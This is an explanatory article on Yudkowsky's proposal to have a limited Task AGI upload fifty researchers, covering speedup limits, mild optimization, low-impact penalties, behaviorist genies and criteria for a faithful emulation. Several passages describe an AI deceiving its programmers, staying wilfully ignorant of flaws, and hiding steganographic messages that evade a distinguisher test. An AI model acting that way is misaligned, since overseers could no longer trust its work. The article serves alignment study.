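# Using a Limited Task AGI to Upload Human Researchers as a Pivotal Act

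## The proposal and the case for it

Using a limited AI to upload human researchers is a hypothetical way to get safely through the invention of very capable artificial intelligence. Developers would first build an AI that has general abilities but takes on only bounded tasks. They would have it scan some researchers' brains and run them as software, far faster than biological brains. The researchers would then use the extra time to work out how to build more powerful AI without disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles he helped start. He gave it as an example of a "pivotal act", a concept he was trying to define, and not as a settled plan.

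The researchers would work on alignment, the problem of making a highly capable AI pursue what its makers intend, without catastrophic side effects. Yudkowsky's proposal rests on the hope that some kinds of AI are easier to align than others, so that people could safely build an easier kind first and use it to help align the harder ones.

The easy kind is the Task AGI (artificial general intelligence). According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, it carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with bounded effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a Sovereign, an AI that independently pursues long-term goals in the world. The limit on effort matters a great deal because an AI that scores a plan higher the more pink cars it yields always has a reason to use more resources. If the order is to paint one car pink, and extra effort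 after that earns nothing, the AI can stop.

A Task AGI would probably be easier to make safe than a Sovereign, for several reasons. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. Its builders can limit its power to what the job requires, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A description of one job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, is hard to write but probably shorter than a description of everything people value. Arbital describes the reduction in difficulty as at most a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that the people giving the orders hold unusual power for as long as they use the system, and may be tempted to misuse it.

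Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued the point with Yudkowsky in the comments there, doubted that a genie would be easier to build than a Sovereign. He thought a genie that needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical compared with an AI that predicts what the human would say, and he expected most errors in such predictions to be harmless. Yudkowsky put the probability that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build at more than 50%. Christiano's worry about constant human involvement seems less pressing for uploading than for running a company or an army, because the operators want only one large job, or a few, from the genie.

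The AGI's task is to produce a whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that person would. An upload is a person running in this form. The speedup is the ratio of the time an upload experiences to the time that passes outside. Nobody has yet uploaded a human.

### What makes an act pivotal

A pivotal act is an action that ensures a good long-term future or makes one much more likely. Arbital's *Pivotal act* sets the horizon at a billion years. Yudkowsky made "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch and should not. He had in mind people who learn that a favourite project matters less than they had hoped, then argue that it is still indirectly relevant.

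In one of his examples, a funder offers grants for AI safety. An applicant would rather write about self-driving trucks and unemployment than about controlling something smarter than its makers, because the applicant knows how to finish the trucking paper. So the applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link may hold, but trucking jobs are only a small one of the many things that affect economic growth.

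Another example is an AI whose operators box it so tightly that it can only prove theorems they chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and throws it away, and the humans learn only that the theorem is provable. This might advance mathematics, which might help with alignment, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. Arbital adds that MIRI would give the device higher priority if somebody found one.

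These examples raise a general question about limited AI: which pivotal act could an AI perform while doing little else, so that it would be much safer to build? Yudkowsky gives Google Maps and a rock with a sum painted on it as examples of systems that are perfectly safe but can do nothing pivotal, and nobody knows how to make some of the more powerful systems safe. Uploading is one candidate for a task that is pivotal but limited enough that an AI might do it safely.

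The term has since narrowed. It used to cover any event that would settle the long-term future, including the destruction of humanity, so researchers had no precise word for acts that would secure a good outcome. From late 2021 they used "pivotal" only for good events and "existential catastrophe" for bad ones. The earlier definition also included events that change the conditions under which a later good or bad outcome comes about, and uploading easily qualifies as one. Under the current definition, an act has to secure a good outcome or drastically raise its probability, so anyone who calls uploading pivotal is also predicting that the uploads would probably do well.

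Many people still used the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, as the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complained. A reply allowed that a delay can qualify if someone pairs it with a way of turning the extra years into a good outcome. Another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection and seldom with one heroic intervention. The defence was that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from here to a good future without some major deliberate action. Someone who expects ordinary layered safety work to be enough has little reason to want any pivotal act, including uploading.

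### The fifty researchers

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a behaviorist genie, a Task AGI that understands matter and technology but does not model minds in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* suggests that such an AI could still manage some important pivotal acts. The genie in this scenario can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that make or inspect objects molecule by molecule. Its operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The genie understands the order and finds a way to carry it out without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The operators then use the device to upload a group of researchers, "say, fifty", and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

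*Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) poses the research problem of how to specify to a Task AGI what counts as an adequate upload. The main use he gives for a solution is to upload people as a pivotal act, and he adds that the uploads must run fast enough to make this worthwhile.

Uploading fifty people would not by itself save or destroy the world. They would still have to solve alignment, and Arbital concedes that they might fail. Yudkowsky calls the upload pivotal because it would give them almost unlimited time to check their work. Without it, the same fifty people would have to hurry because they would be racing everyone else at equal speed. The best strategy after the upload therefore differs drastically from the best strategy before it.

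Yudkowsky also answers the charge that this is the trucking argument again, with research hours in place of jobs. Paying for one more alignment paper adds a little to a large pool of research, whereas the genie would make the world's only uploads, which could do decades or centuries of unrushed serial research. He thinks this alone could plausibly make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all of the future's possible value and one that achieves nearly none. He offers no estimate to support this strong claim. The argument also depends on timing, because having the only uploads would matter much less if a rival project could make its own a month later.

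He used a deck of cards to illustrate how large an effect he had in mind. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people; red aces are good for humanity and black ones are bad. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it for good. Most cards, such as a better chess program or a voice assistant, have no effect on what comes later. A card that slowed the deal by 1% would not be pivotal either, nor would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though the latter would be highly desirable. The hope is that uploading the researchers would be a card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red, after which the dealing continues. These percentages illustrate how large a change must be to count as pivotal and are not a forecast.

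Yudkowsky also listed events that fall short of being pivotal, among them curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that neither Lean's own checker nor an independently written one found errors.

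Alignment is still unsolved, so the classification has held up. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asked whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. If it is, such AI is closer than people thought, and the proof does not make it any more likely to be aligned.

### How much time the speedup buys

At a speedup of 10,000 to 1, a subjective decade takes just under nine hours of outside time, and a subjective century takes 3.65 days. In a month of outside time, each researcher lives through about 833 years, and the fifty together gain about 41,700 researcher-years.

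An employer with enough money could in principle buy that total by hiring half a million researchers for a month, but they could not do the same work, because a month is too short to reach results that depend on centuries of earlier ones. This is why Yudkowsky emphasizes *serial* research. Serial speed also affects how long AGI would have to be delayed. A plan that needs a century of thought would normally require a century of delay, but with these uploads a week might be enough.

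Yudkowsky mentions nanocomputers as possible hardware but does not derive a speed from them. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, cites a straightforward comparison of transistors with neurons that gives ratios like 25 million, and notes that power and heat would set the limit. On that comparison, 10,000 is not extravagant. It is still an assumption, though the arithmetic has a more serious problem.

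The uploads think faster, but the world outside does not speed up with them. An experiment that takes one day outside takes 27 subjective years. A colleague outside who needs a week to comment on a draft returns it after 190 years. Computer scientists describe this kind of bottleneck with Amdahl's law. Let *w* be the share of a project, measured in working time at ordinary speed, that has to wait on the outside world, and let *N* be the speedup of the rest. The gain for the whole project is then

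1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*N*)

If *N* is 10,000 and *w* is 1%, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.000099, so the gain is about 99 times instead of 10,000. Other values of *w* give the following gains.

| Share of the work that waits on the outside world | Overall gain | Outside time for a century of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 3.65 days |
| 0.1% | 909 times | 40 days |
| 1% | 99 times | about 1 year |
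| 10% | 10 times | about 10 years |

If 1% of the work depends on the outside world and can't be sped up, the month yields about 410 researcher-years instead of 41,700. Faster hardware would hardly help, since raising the speedup from 10,000 to a million would increase the overall gain only from 99-fold to 100-fold. A speedup of 100 would already give a 50-fold gain. So a speedup of 10,000 matters only if the work is almost entirely thought. Otherwise, the uploads would gain more from reducing their dependence on the outside world.

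The researchers could run many experiments at once and work on theory while they wait for results, whereas Amdahl's law assumes they would be idle. They could also slow themselves down to ordinary speed to avoid experiencing a 27-year wait for one result. But when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, planning can't shorten the sequence. A hundred successive month-long training runs would take more than eight years in the outside world, whoever designs them.

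### How much of alignment is pure thought

Gwern's essay examines isolated fast thinking on its own. The chamber in its title comes from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people are shut inside for a day, during which they experience a year, a speedup of 365 to 1. Gwern finds surprisingly few real-world uses for it. A researcher inside would soon hit an obstacle that one email could clear, but might have to wait up to a year to send it. Research is also social, and people without outside critics pursue unproductive ideas or make small mistakes that ruin their work. The benefit is smaller in more concrete fields. Pure mathematicians would suffer least, although Gwern doubts that their work is urgent enough to justify using the chamber.

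In the second half of the essay, Gwern argues that uploads avoid most of these limits. They can reach the internet, if slowly, and they can rely on the world's power plants and chip factories instead of bringing a year's supplies. They do not age, so a decade of study does not use up part of a fixed lifespan, and their minds can be changed in ways that a biological brain cannot. Gwern concludes that people who scoff at fast "brains in a box" are picturing the chamber and overlooking these differences.

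That conclusion seems right for uploads in general, but less certain for fifty people running at 10,000 to 1. Contact with the outside world would be much slower for them. A web page that loads in one second would take six minutes of subjective time at 365 to 1, and almost three hours at 10,000 to 1. Gwern also remarks that any group of academics who shut themselves away for a millennium would very probably be a waste of talent. Fifty uploads would live through a millennium in 36.5 days, and an internet connection would not give them critics who could keep up. The obvious remedies are to upload more people, choose ones who disagree with each other, and stop at intervals for outside review. Stopping for a week every subjective century would slow the work, but each century of thought would still take less than eleven days of outside time, including the stop.

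Uploads would also be at a disadvantage because their computers would not speed up with them, as a laptop carried into the chamber would. To an upload running at 10,000 times human speed, a 3 gigahertz processor would seem to run at 300 kilohertz, slower than the home computers of the late 1970s. Nanocomputers would help, as would using very many processors at once, but computation would still feel scarce to researchers with so much time.

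How this affects the proposal depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Some of it looks like mathematics. Arbital gives the example of describing a self-modifying agent that provably keeps a stable goal system, and people could work on that for centuries with little besides each other and a proof checker. If the whole problem is like that, the top row of the table is roughly right. But much current alignment research consists of training models and testing how they behave, and even 10% looks like a low guess for the share of that work that has to wait for machines. The uploads would then amount to a laboratory at most ten times faster than its rivals, which would be useful, but it is much harder to believe that it would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%.

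A mixed case may be the most likely. Long theoretical work could reduce the number of experiments needed, and people with decades to prepare would presumably waste fewer experiments, but nobody has measured by how much. The Riemann proof is a poor guide because Lean could check it, while no program can yet check that an AI is aligned.

### The premises

The 90% in the card comparison applies only once the uploads are running. Before that, the developers need a limited AI that is still useful, a way to tell it what they want, and enough time to build the uploads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, and that a failed attempt leaves the deck as it was. The chance of a red ace, judged before anyone starts, then comes to about 51%. A failed attempt could also make things worse, because Arbital counts among the existential catastrophes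 a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the brain's algorithms and leads quickly to an unaligned AI. The case for the proposal needs all of the following to be true:

1. Developers can limit an AI enough to make it safe and still have it do something this difficult.
2. They can tell it what a faithful upload is.
3. They can build the uploads before anyone builds a dangerous AI.
4. The uploads would solve alignment, and would stay trustworthy while they did it.
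5. The outside world would hold still for long enough.

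## Telling a limited AI what counts as a faithful upload

The genie in Yudkowsky's scenario has to invent a brain scanner that nobody today could build, and its operators have to be able to trust it while it does so. The hope is to make it trustworthy by leaving out abilities that such a narrow job does not need. Arbital's *Limited AGI* recommends never running a dangerous search, which should be easier than making sure the search returns a safe answer.

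Abilities are hard to separate. A general intelligence has no handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes separately, so nobody can build the two abilities at different levels of skill. For uploading, the builders would want great skill in chemistry and cell biology and very little in persuasion, but they can't simply leave persuasion out if all these skills come from the same general capacity to learn and plan. More resources and intelligence also help with almost any goal, so the builders would have to work throughout the system to suppress the drive to acquire them.

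### Limits on effort and side effects

Giving an AI a limited goal does not guarantee limited behaviour. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to its score, but the AI can still raise its expected score by making the first more certain. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and there is always another precaution to take. The builders could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. That rule permits modest plans but also extreme ones, such as building a second AI that makes the chance of success as high as it can.

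Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the missing kind of AI, which does the job well enough, stops, and does not create anything that tries harder. The page treats Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" as a step toward this. A quantilizer aims for a random outcome from, say, the best 1% rather than the single best one, and it has some reason not to rewrite itself as a maximizer. However, it may fall short when a good outcome is very improbable to begin with, as a working upload seems to be.

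Builders also want the AI to have a low impact, meaning that it avoids harmful side effects by avoiding large side effects of any kind. The hope is that "large" is easier to define than "harmful". In the version that Arbital's *Low impact* examines, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and any other policy π carries a penalty in proportion to how far it moves the world from where π₀ would have left it:

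penalty(π) ∝ E[distance(outcome under π, outcome under π₀)]

An AI that cured cancer under this rule might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. It might also set up weather control so that its later actions disturb nothing. Or it might deliberately cause a hurricane, since any action eventually rearranges the atmosphere and the storm would add little to the penalty.

Uploading makes this harder because its purpose is to have a large effect on the future. A penalty on total impact would favour uploads who never accomplish anything. Exempting everything that follows from the completed task would permit too much, since an AI asked to paint something could then use paint made of self-replicating machines. Arbital's fallback is to use the impact measure only to sort a plan's effects by size, so that the operators learn of every large one. That seems to suit uploading fairly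 well, as there is one big plan and the operators can study it for as long as competition from rivals allows.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, adds that the AI should ask before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources. It should also have an abort button that switches off any nanomachines the AI has already made. He also suggests conservatism. An AI that has seen twenty good burritos should make another very like them, so nobody has to think of showing it a poisoned burrito labelled as bad. Conservatism helps less with uploading, because nobody has a good upload to show the AI.

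Christiano would rather have the AI learn most of this. When people rejected plans with huge side effects, the AI would learn to avoid such plans. One objection in the discussion of *Low impact* is that the builders of a realistic limited AGI will not want to make it so intelligent that they can assume it will learn all of this.

### An AI that does not model minds

The behaviorist genie carries limitation further, because it may use only those models of minds that its builders have approved. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside a person's head. Arbital lists four dangers that the restriction might reduce:

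- The AI might deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- It might improve itself repeatedly.
- It might model distant, hostile superintelligences.
- It might commit mindcrime, which is harm to conscious beings that an AI creates inside its own computations.

Mindcrime could happen without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that the model that best predicts a human being may be detailed enough to be a person. An AI looking for that model might try millions of candidates and delete the ones that turned out wrong. The builders need a test that identifies computations that are not persons. It must return 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, so any computation that gets a 0 is safe to run. A test that always returned 1 would meet this requirement, but it would not let the AI think. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test.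 The builders could not easily ask the AI to find one, since it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

A behaviorist genie that can modify itself would need such a test for its hypotheses and its own subprograms, and would have to keep applying it after every modification. Arbital also considers an AI that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself. Its makers would have to approve each new subject before the AI could model it, and they would never approve programmer manipulation or distant superintelligences as subjects. This looks more practical, but it depends on constant vigilance. If the AI asked to model a new aspect of human beings every second, its monitors would face 86,400 requests a day.

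The restriction also conflicts with having the AI ask users for clarification, because an AI can't notice that an order is ambiguous without some idea of what people mean. Arbital suggests an exception that lets the AI model its programmers' intentions well enough to be useful but too crudely to manipulate them. Nobody knows whether a useful model can be comfortably less detailed than one that would allow manipulation.

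The AI is forbidden to model minds, yet it has to copy fifty of them. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because an AI that understands cells might reproduce a brain without understanding the person. But the uploads have to run much faster than the originals, on different hardware, so the AI has to leave out some details of the brain. Choosing which ones is much harder without understanding the mind, just as it is harder to retype a stained letter if you can't read the language.

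Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a further reason for the restriction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the reviewers' approval, so a design that looks good may not be good. If it has no such model, looking good is better evidence of being good. Similarly, when a newly uploaded researcher seems sane, that is better evidence of sanity if the genie had no model of what would seem sane to an interviewer.

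Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that people may not know what to do with an AI that does not model humans. Such an AI might excel at atomically precise manufacturing, for instance, but it is not obvious how that would lead to a good future. Uploading is one possible answer, because the uploads would supply the human judgement that the AI lacks.

Christiano thought the behaviorist genie was too unlikely to deserve much attention. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world, or a single group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He would consider that a "super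 scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in another way.

His point about usefulness, like his worry about constant human involvement, matters less for a project that needs only one brain scanner. His point about the bug is harder to answer. Arbital grants that a behaviorist genie would still need most of the other safety work, so the restriction is better seen as an extra layer of protection than as a way to make a dangerous AI safe. The restriction also answers the mindcrime objection, which is separate from control because an AI could obey every order and still create and delete people while working out how to carry one out.

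### What the copy has to preserve

Suppose the developers have their genie. They still have to tell it which copies are acceptable, the problem that Yudkowsky set out in April 2016. Let *D* be a physical process that, if it ran for long enough, would produce trustworthy information of great value. In this case *D* is a group of researchers with, say, a century to think. Let *S_D* be a simulation of *D* that runs faster. The simulation is adequate if using it gives people the same expected value *V* as using *D*, to within a small amount ε (epsilon):

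|E[*V* using *S_D*] − E[*V* using *D*]| ≤ ε

The definition does not mention neurons. An upload could have quite different thoughts from the original and still be adequate, provided that its research was as good and as trustworthy. The operators can't just give the genie this definition, because a behaviorist genie would not know what alignment research is worth or how a change in a brain would affect that research, and it would need to know both to apply the definition.

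An exact copy would avoid the question, but the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow large. For example, a hypothetical difference of one part in a billion that doubled every second would be as large as the signal after 30 seconds. Any simulation will round a number somewhere, so an upload will soon be thinking something that the original would not have thought at that moment. This does no harm by itself. Small accidents also change what a biological researcher thinks on a given afternoon, and nobody concludes that the researcher has become someone else. The difficulty is specifying which differences are harmless.

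The obvious order, to preserve the brain's function and let the details vary, doesn't tell the genie which function to preserve. The brain performs many functions, and nobody cares about most of them. Yudkowsky gives the example of parity, whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even. The brain can be seen as computing this just as truly as it computes a proof, and one extra activation anywhere gives the wrong answer. People regard the proof as the function and the parity as an accident because they value proofs. So an order to preserve "function" again depends on human values that it doesn't specify.

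His example of a harmful difference is a slight but consistent error in how the genie models serotonin, a signalling chemical in the brain. The error might turn the upload into a psychopath who is still good at mathematics. But the fifty uploads are about to decide how the world builds superintelligence, so they need a sound character as much as skill. By the definition above, the simulation would therefore be badly inadequate.

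Yudkowsky hopes for a criterion of faithfulness that is stricter than necessary but simpler to state, just as "low impact" may be simpler than "low bad impact". It would rule out the serotonin error, along with many changes that nobody would mind. It must also allow the brain to be simulated at a coarser level than individual quarks, for the sake of speed.

### Testing small pieces of brain

The genie could check its work by running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each and comparing them with real ones, but this might create millions of people and kill them ten seconds later. Yudkowsky would prefer a criterion that applies to single neurons, to the synapses between them, and at most to two interacting cortical columns, which are small clusters of neurons that run through the thickness of the cortex. The hope is that if these pieces are faithful, the whole brain will be too, so the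 genie can check its work without running a person.

Small errors in the parts of a simulation can cancel or accumulate, depending on how they are related. In an illustrative example, a neuron sums 10,000 equal inputs. If each simulated input is wrong by about 1%, independently and in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the typical error in the total is 1% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01%. If every input is 1% too strong, the total is also 1% too strong, an error 100 times larger. A test that passes any input within 1% of the real one would pass both simulations.

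A tester who suspects serotonin can catch that fault by averaging over many synapses, which cancels the random errors and leaves the shared one. The greater danger is a pattern of errors that nobody thinks to look for by averaging over the right groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 inputs are 1% too strong and the other half 1% too weak. The overall average is correct, but a circuit that compares the two halves will register a 2% difference where there should be none. Yudkowsky's example is a phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. A change that small in one neuron is lost in thermal noise, but such changes could matter a great deal if they pointed the same way in every neuron, relative to some larger property of the brain.

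Yudkowsky (2015) had made a similar argument against Christiano's AI that predicts people's answers instead of asking for them. Christiano claimed that replacing most of a genie's consultations with predictions would lead to catastrophe only if a prediction was wrong or the original genie would have failed as well. Yudkowsky thought this seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong", but worried about small errors adding up. For example, a person might raise an important objection in about one round of orders out of a hundred. A system that makes the best guess each time will always predict that the person won't object, so it is right in 99 rounds out of 100, but the objection never comes up. None of these predictions is obviously and badly wrong, which is the only kind of error Christiano wanted to count.

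Tests on two columns also miss anything that appears only in a whole brain or over a long time. The uploads are supposed to work for subjective decades or centuries, and a slow drift in mood or memory would hardly show in a few seconds of activity in a small piece of cortex.

The operators could supplement the local tests by uploading a volunteer who had agreed in advance. The upload could run at ordinary speed among friends and colleagues, and the operators could pause it, without deleting it, if something seemed wrong. This might well reveal that the upload was a psychopath. It would not reveal an illness that takes ten years to develop unless everyone waited ten years, and the friends could not keep up with an upload running at high speed. The genie would also need some criterion for a faithful upload before there was a device for the volunteer to try.

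### Christiano's distinguisher

In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano proposed that a simulation is good enough if it is hard to tell from the real thing by its inputs and outputs. Under this standard, nobody has to list the properties that matter. He made "hard" precise by having one system (the modeller) produce the simulation while an equally competent system (the distinguisher) tries to tell its behaviour from the original's. Researchers train some neural networks this way, such as when one network generates images and another learns to spot the fakes. Chaos is no longer an objection in principle, because the simulation only has to behave in a way the original might have behaved. Christiano thought that a powerful distinguisher would probably find any important difference.

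Yudkowsky (2016) replied three days after posting the page and was more hopeful than Christiano had expected. He thought it very possible that if a reasonably smart system can't detect any expected difference in the behaviour of neural columns, the simulated human is faithful. He then listed three ways in which the plan could fail:

- **The AI may avoid finding out.** A standard of "no differences you know about" concerns the AI's knowledge and not the brain. In some obscure way, the AI might manage not to know about inconvenient differences.
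- **The tests may be too small.** The operators will not let a limited AI compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of brains in vats. Tests on columns could then miss small differences in neurons that add up to an 80% probability of schizophrenia.
- **The distinguisher may always win.** An equally smart opponent may be able to spot every simulation, particularly one simplified enough to run at a useful speed. Good and bad uploads would then fail alike, and the test would say nothing about which was which. Yudkowsky thought this repairable, though perhaps not easily.

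Christiano agreed that a distinguisher that always wins is a big problem, and called it the more real version of the point that perfect simulation is impossible. He added that it is part of why adversarial training is finicky in practice. The problem does not arise for every process. If the output is a single yes or no, the modeller only has to give each answer with the right probability, but a brain's output is far richer.

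His partial remedy for other tasks, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to do the job in a way that the AI can easily copy. Neurons can't adjust their behavior to help the AI, so the remedy does not seem to carry over to uploading. Retrodiction, an approach described in *safe training for imitators*, avoids the contest. The imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the answer a human actually produced. In principle, the same method could score a modeller's predictions of recordings from brain tissue. But the score would cover only what someone had recorded, so the worry about small tests would remain.

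Christiano also worried about the opposite failure, in which even an equally smart distinguisher can't tell a poor simulation from a good one. He mentioned steganography, which is hiding a message inside innocent-looking data. A simulation could be bad because it contains a secret message that no distinguisher can detect.

This failure may be the most troubling one for the proposal as a whole. Noise and careless simplification would rarely produce a flaw so well hidden, but a genie with aims of its own might. The operators then can't rely on the distinguisher to make up for a genie they don't trust, so their ability to describe a faithful upload depends on their ability to build a safe genie.

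### Later work on testing emulations

No later work seems to have taken up Yudkowsky's criterion directly. Nobody has shown how closely simulated neurons must match real ones for a whole person to stay sane. Neuroscientists have worked on the related question of how to judge a brain model, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says the field has no agreed benchmark for a successful emulation and that no single one is likely to be enough. It suggests combining tests of whether a model can predict recorded neural activity, control a body realistically, and respond as the real brain does when experimenters disturb it, for example by switching chosen neurons on with light.

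Disturbing the brain is a useful addition to Christiano's scheme, because two systems can behave alike until something disturbs them. It might expose the circuit that compares two halves of its inputs, if the experimenters happened to disturb one half, but it probably wouldn't reveal hidden messages.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) separates two questions about simplified brain models: whether the model preserves chosen large-scale properties of the detailed simulation it came from, and whether the model, together with its assumptions about wiring, delays and noise, reproduces signals measured in real brains. A model can match the detailed simulation but fail to reproduce brain scans, and a model fitted to scans may not correspond to any detailed simulation. Both standards fall short of the full biological truth, because the detailed simulation contains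 assumptions and the measurements are incomplete.

A genie that first built a slow, detailed model of a researcher and then simplified it for speed would face both questions. It could easily compare the fast model with the slow one very thoroughly, because it could read every number in each. But if the slow model got serotonin wrong, the fast one could have exactly the same error and still pass the comparison.

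## Whether uploads could be built before dangerous AI

Developers who could perfectly describe a faithful upload would still have to build one before dangerous AI arrived. They would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model much faster than a brain runs. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the genie does most of this. The state of human research gives some idea of how much work that would be. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

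### Scanning a brain

Researchers map a brain's wiring after death. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The finished map of which neurons connect to which is a connectome. By late 2025 the field had got this far:

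| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete brain, with over 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, holding about 120,000 neurons, few of them proofread |
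| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread |

Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Proofreading used to account for most of the cost. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recounts a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread. Newer software makes at most a tenth as many important errors, which has cut the cost of proofreading to roughly that of imaging. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging one at Wellcome's price would cost $600–900 billion.

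In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it that year in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* with Anders Sandberg, who had co-written a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. The plan relied on expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can see details that are normally too small for it. His estimate of the cost went like this:

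- A human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it 11-fold in each direction gives 1.9 cubic metres.
- One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time.
- Finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

The method has become faster since then. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace the neurons. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take about 100,000 microscopes ten years.

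Dalrymple also considered synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. He estimated that ten years of scanning with them would cost about $3 billion, assuming engineers could make them ten times faster. But X-rays show the shapes of neurons and can pick out very few kinds of molecule, so this option works only if shape is enough for an upload.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

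A wiring diagram shows that one neuron connects to another, but not what the connection does. Electron microscopy reveals little about which chemical the first neuron releases, which receptors the second one has, or where its ion channels are (the pores that carry its electrical signals). It also misses most of the signalling molecules that spread between neurons and change how whole circuits behave. Because a scan captures a single moment, it may show how strong a synapse was at death, but not the rules by which experience would have changed it.

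Wiring alone is surprisingly predictive in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons from the fly connectome. They used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. They fitted only one number, the strength per synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would drive a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, most of them about feeding and grooming. It models some reflexes well, but it is far from an upload of a fly, because its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them and it leaves out the slower chemical signals and the direct electrical links between cells.

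In a larger brain, researchers can't directly measure what the wiring diagram omits, because light scatters in brain tissue and no foreseeable instrument will record every neuron in a living mouse at a useful speed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore recommends learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying the same rules to mammals. Some evidence supports this approach. In one area of mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

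Dalrymple argued in 2023 that an upload would need only part of the missing information. People react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap between two neurons, so everything else involved in a quick reaction must be electrical. Voltages in tissue exist only across membranes. Copying the membranes and synapses, along with the density of each important kind of protein in them, should therefore be enough. He guessed that there were at least dozens of such kinds. He gave a 70% chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle, and a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be.

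One of his ideas was to stain a sample for a few proteins, wash it, and stain it again for others. Kang and colleagues (2024) have since used this method to make more than 20 proteins visible in a single specimen of mouse brain. That obstacle therefore looks smaller than it did in 2023, although the whole of a human brain would need the same treatment.

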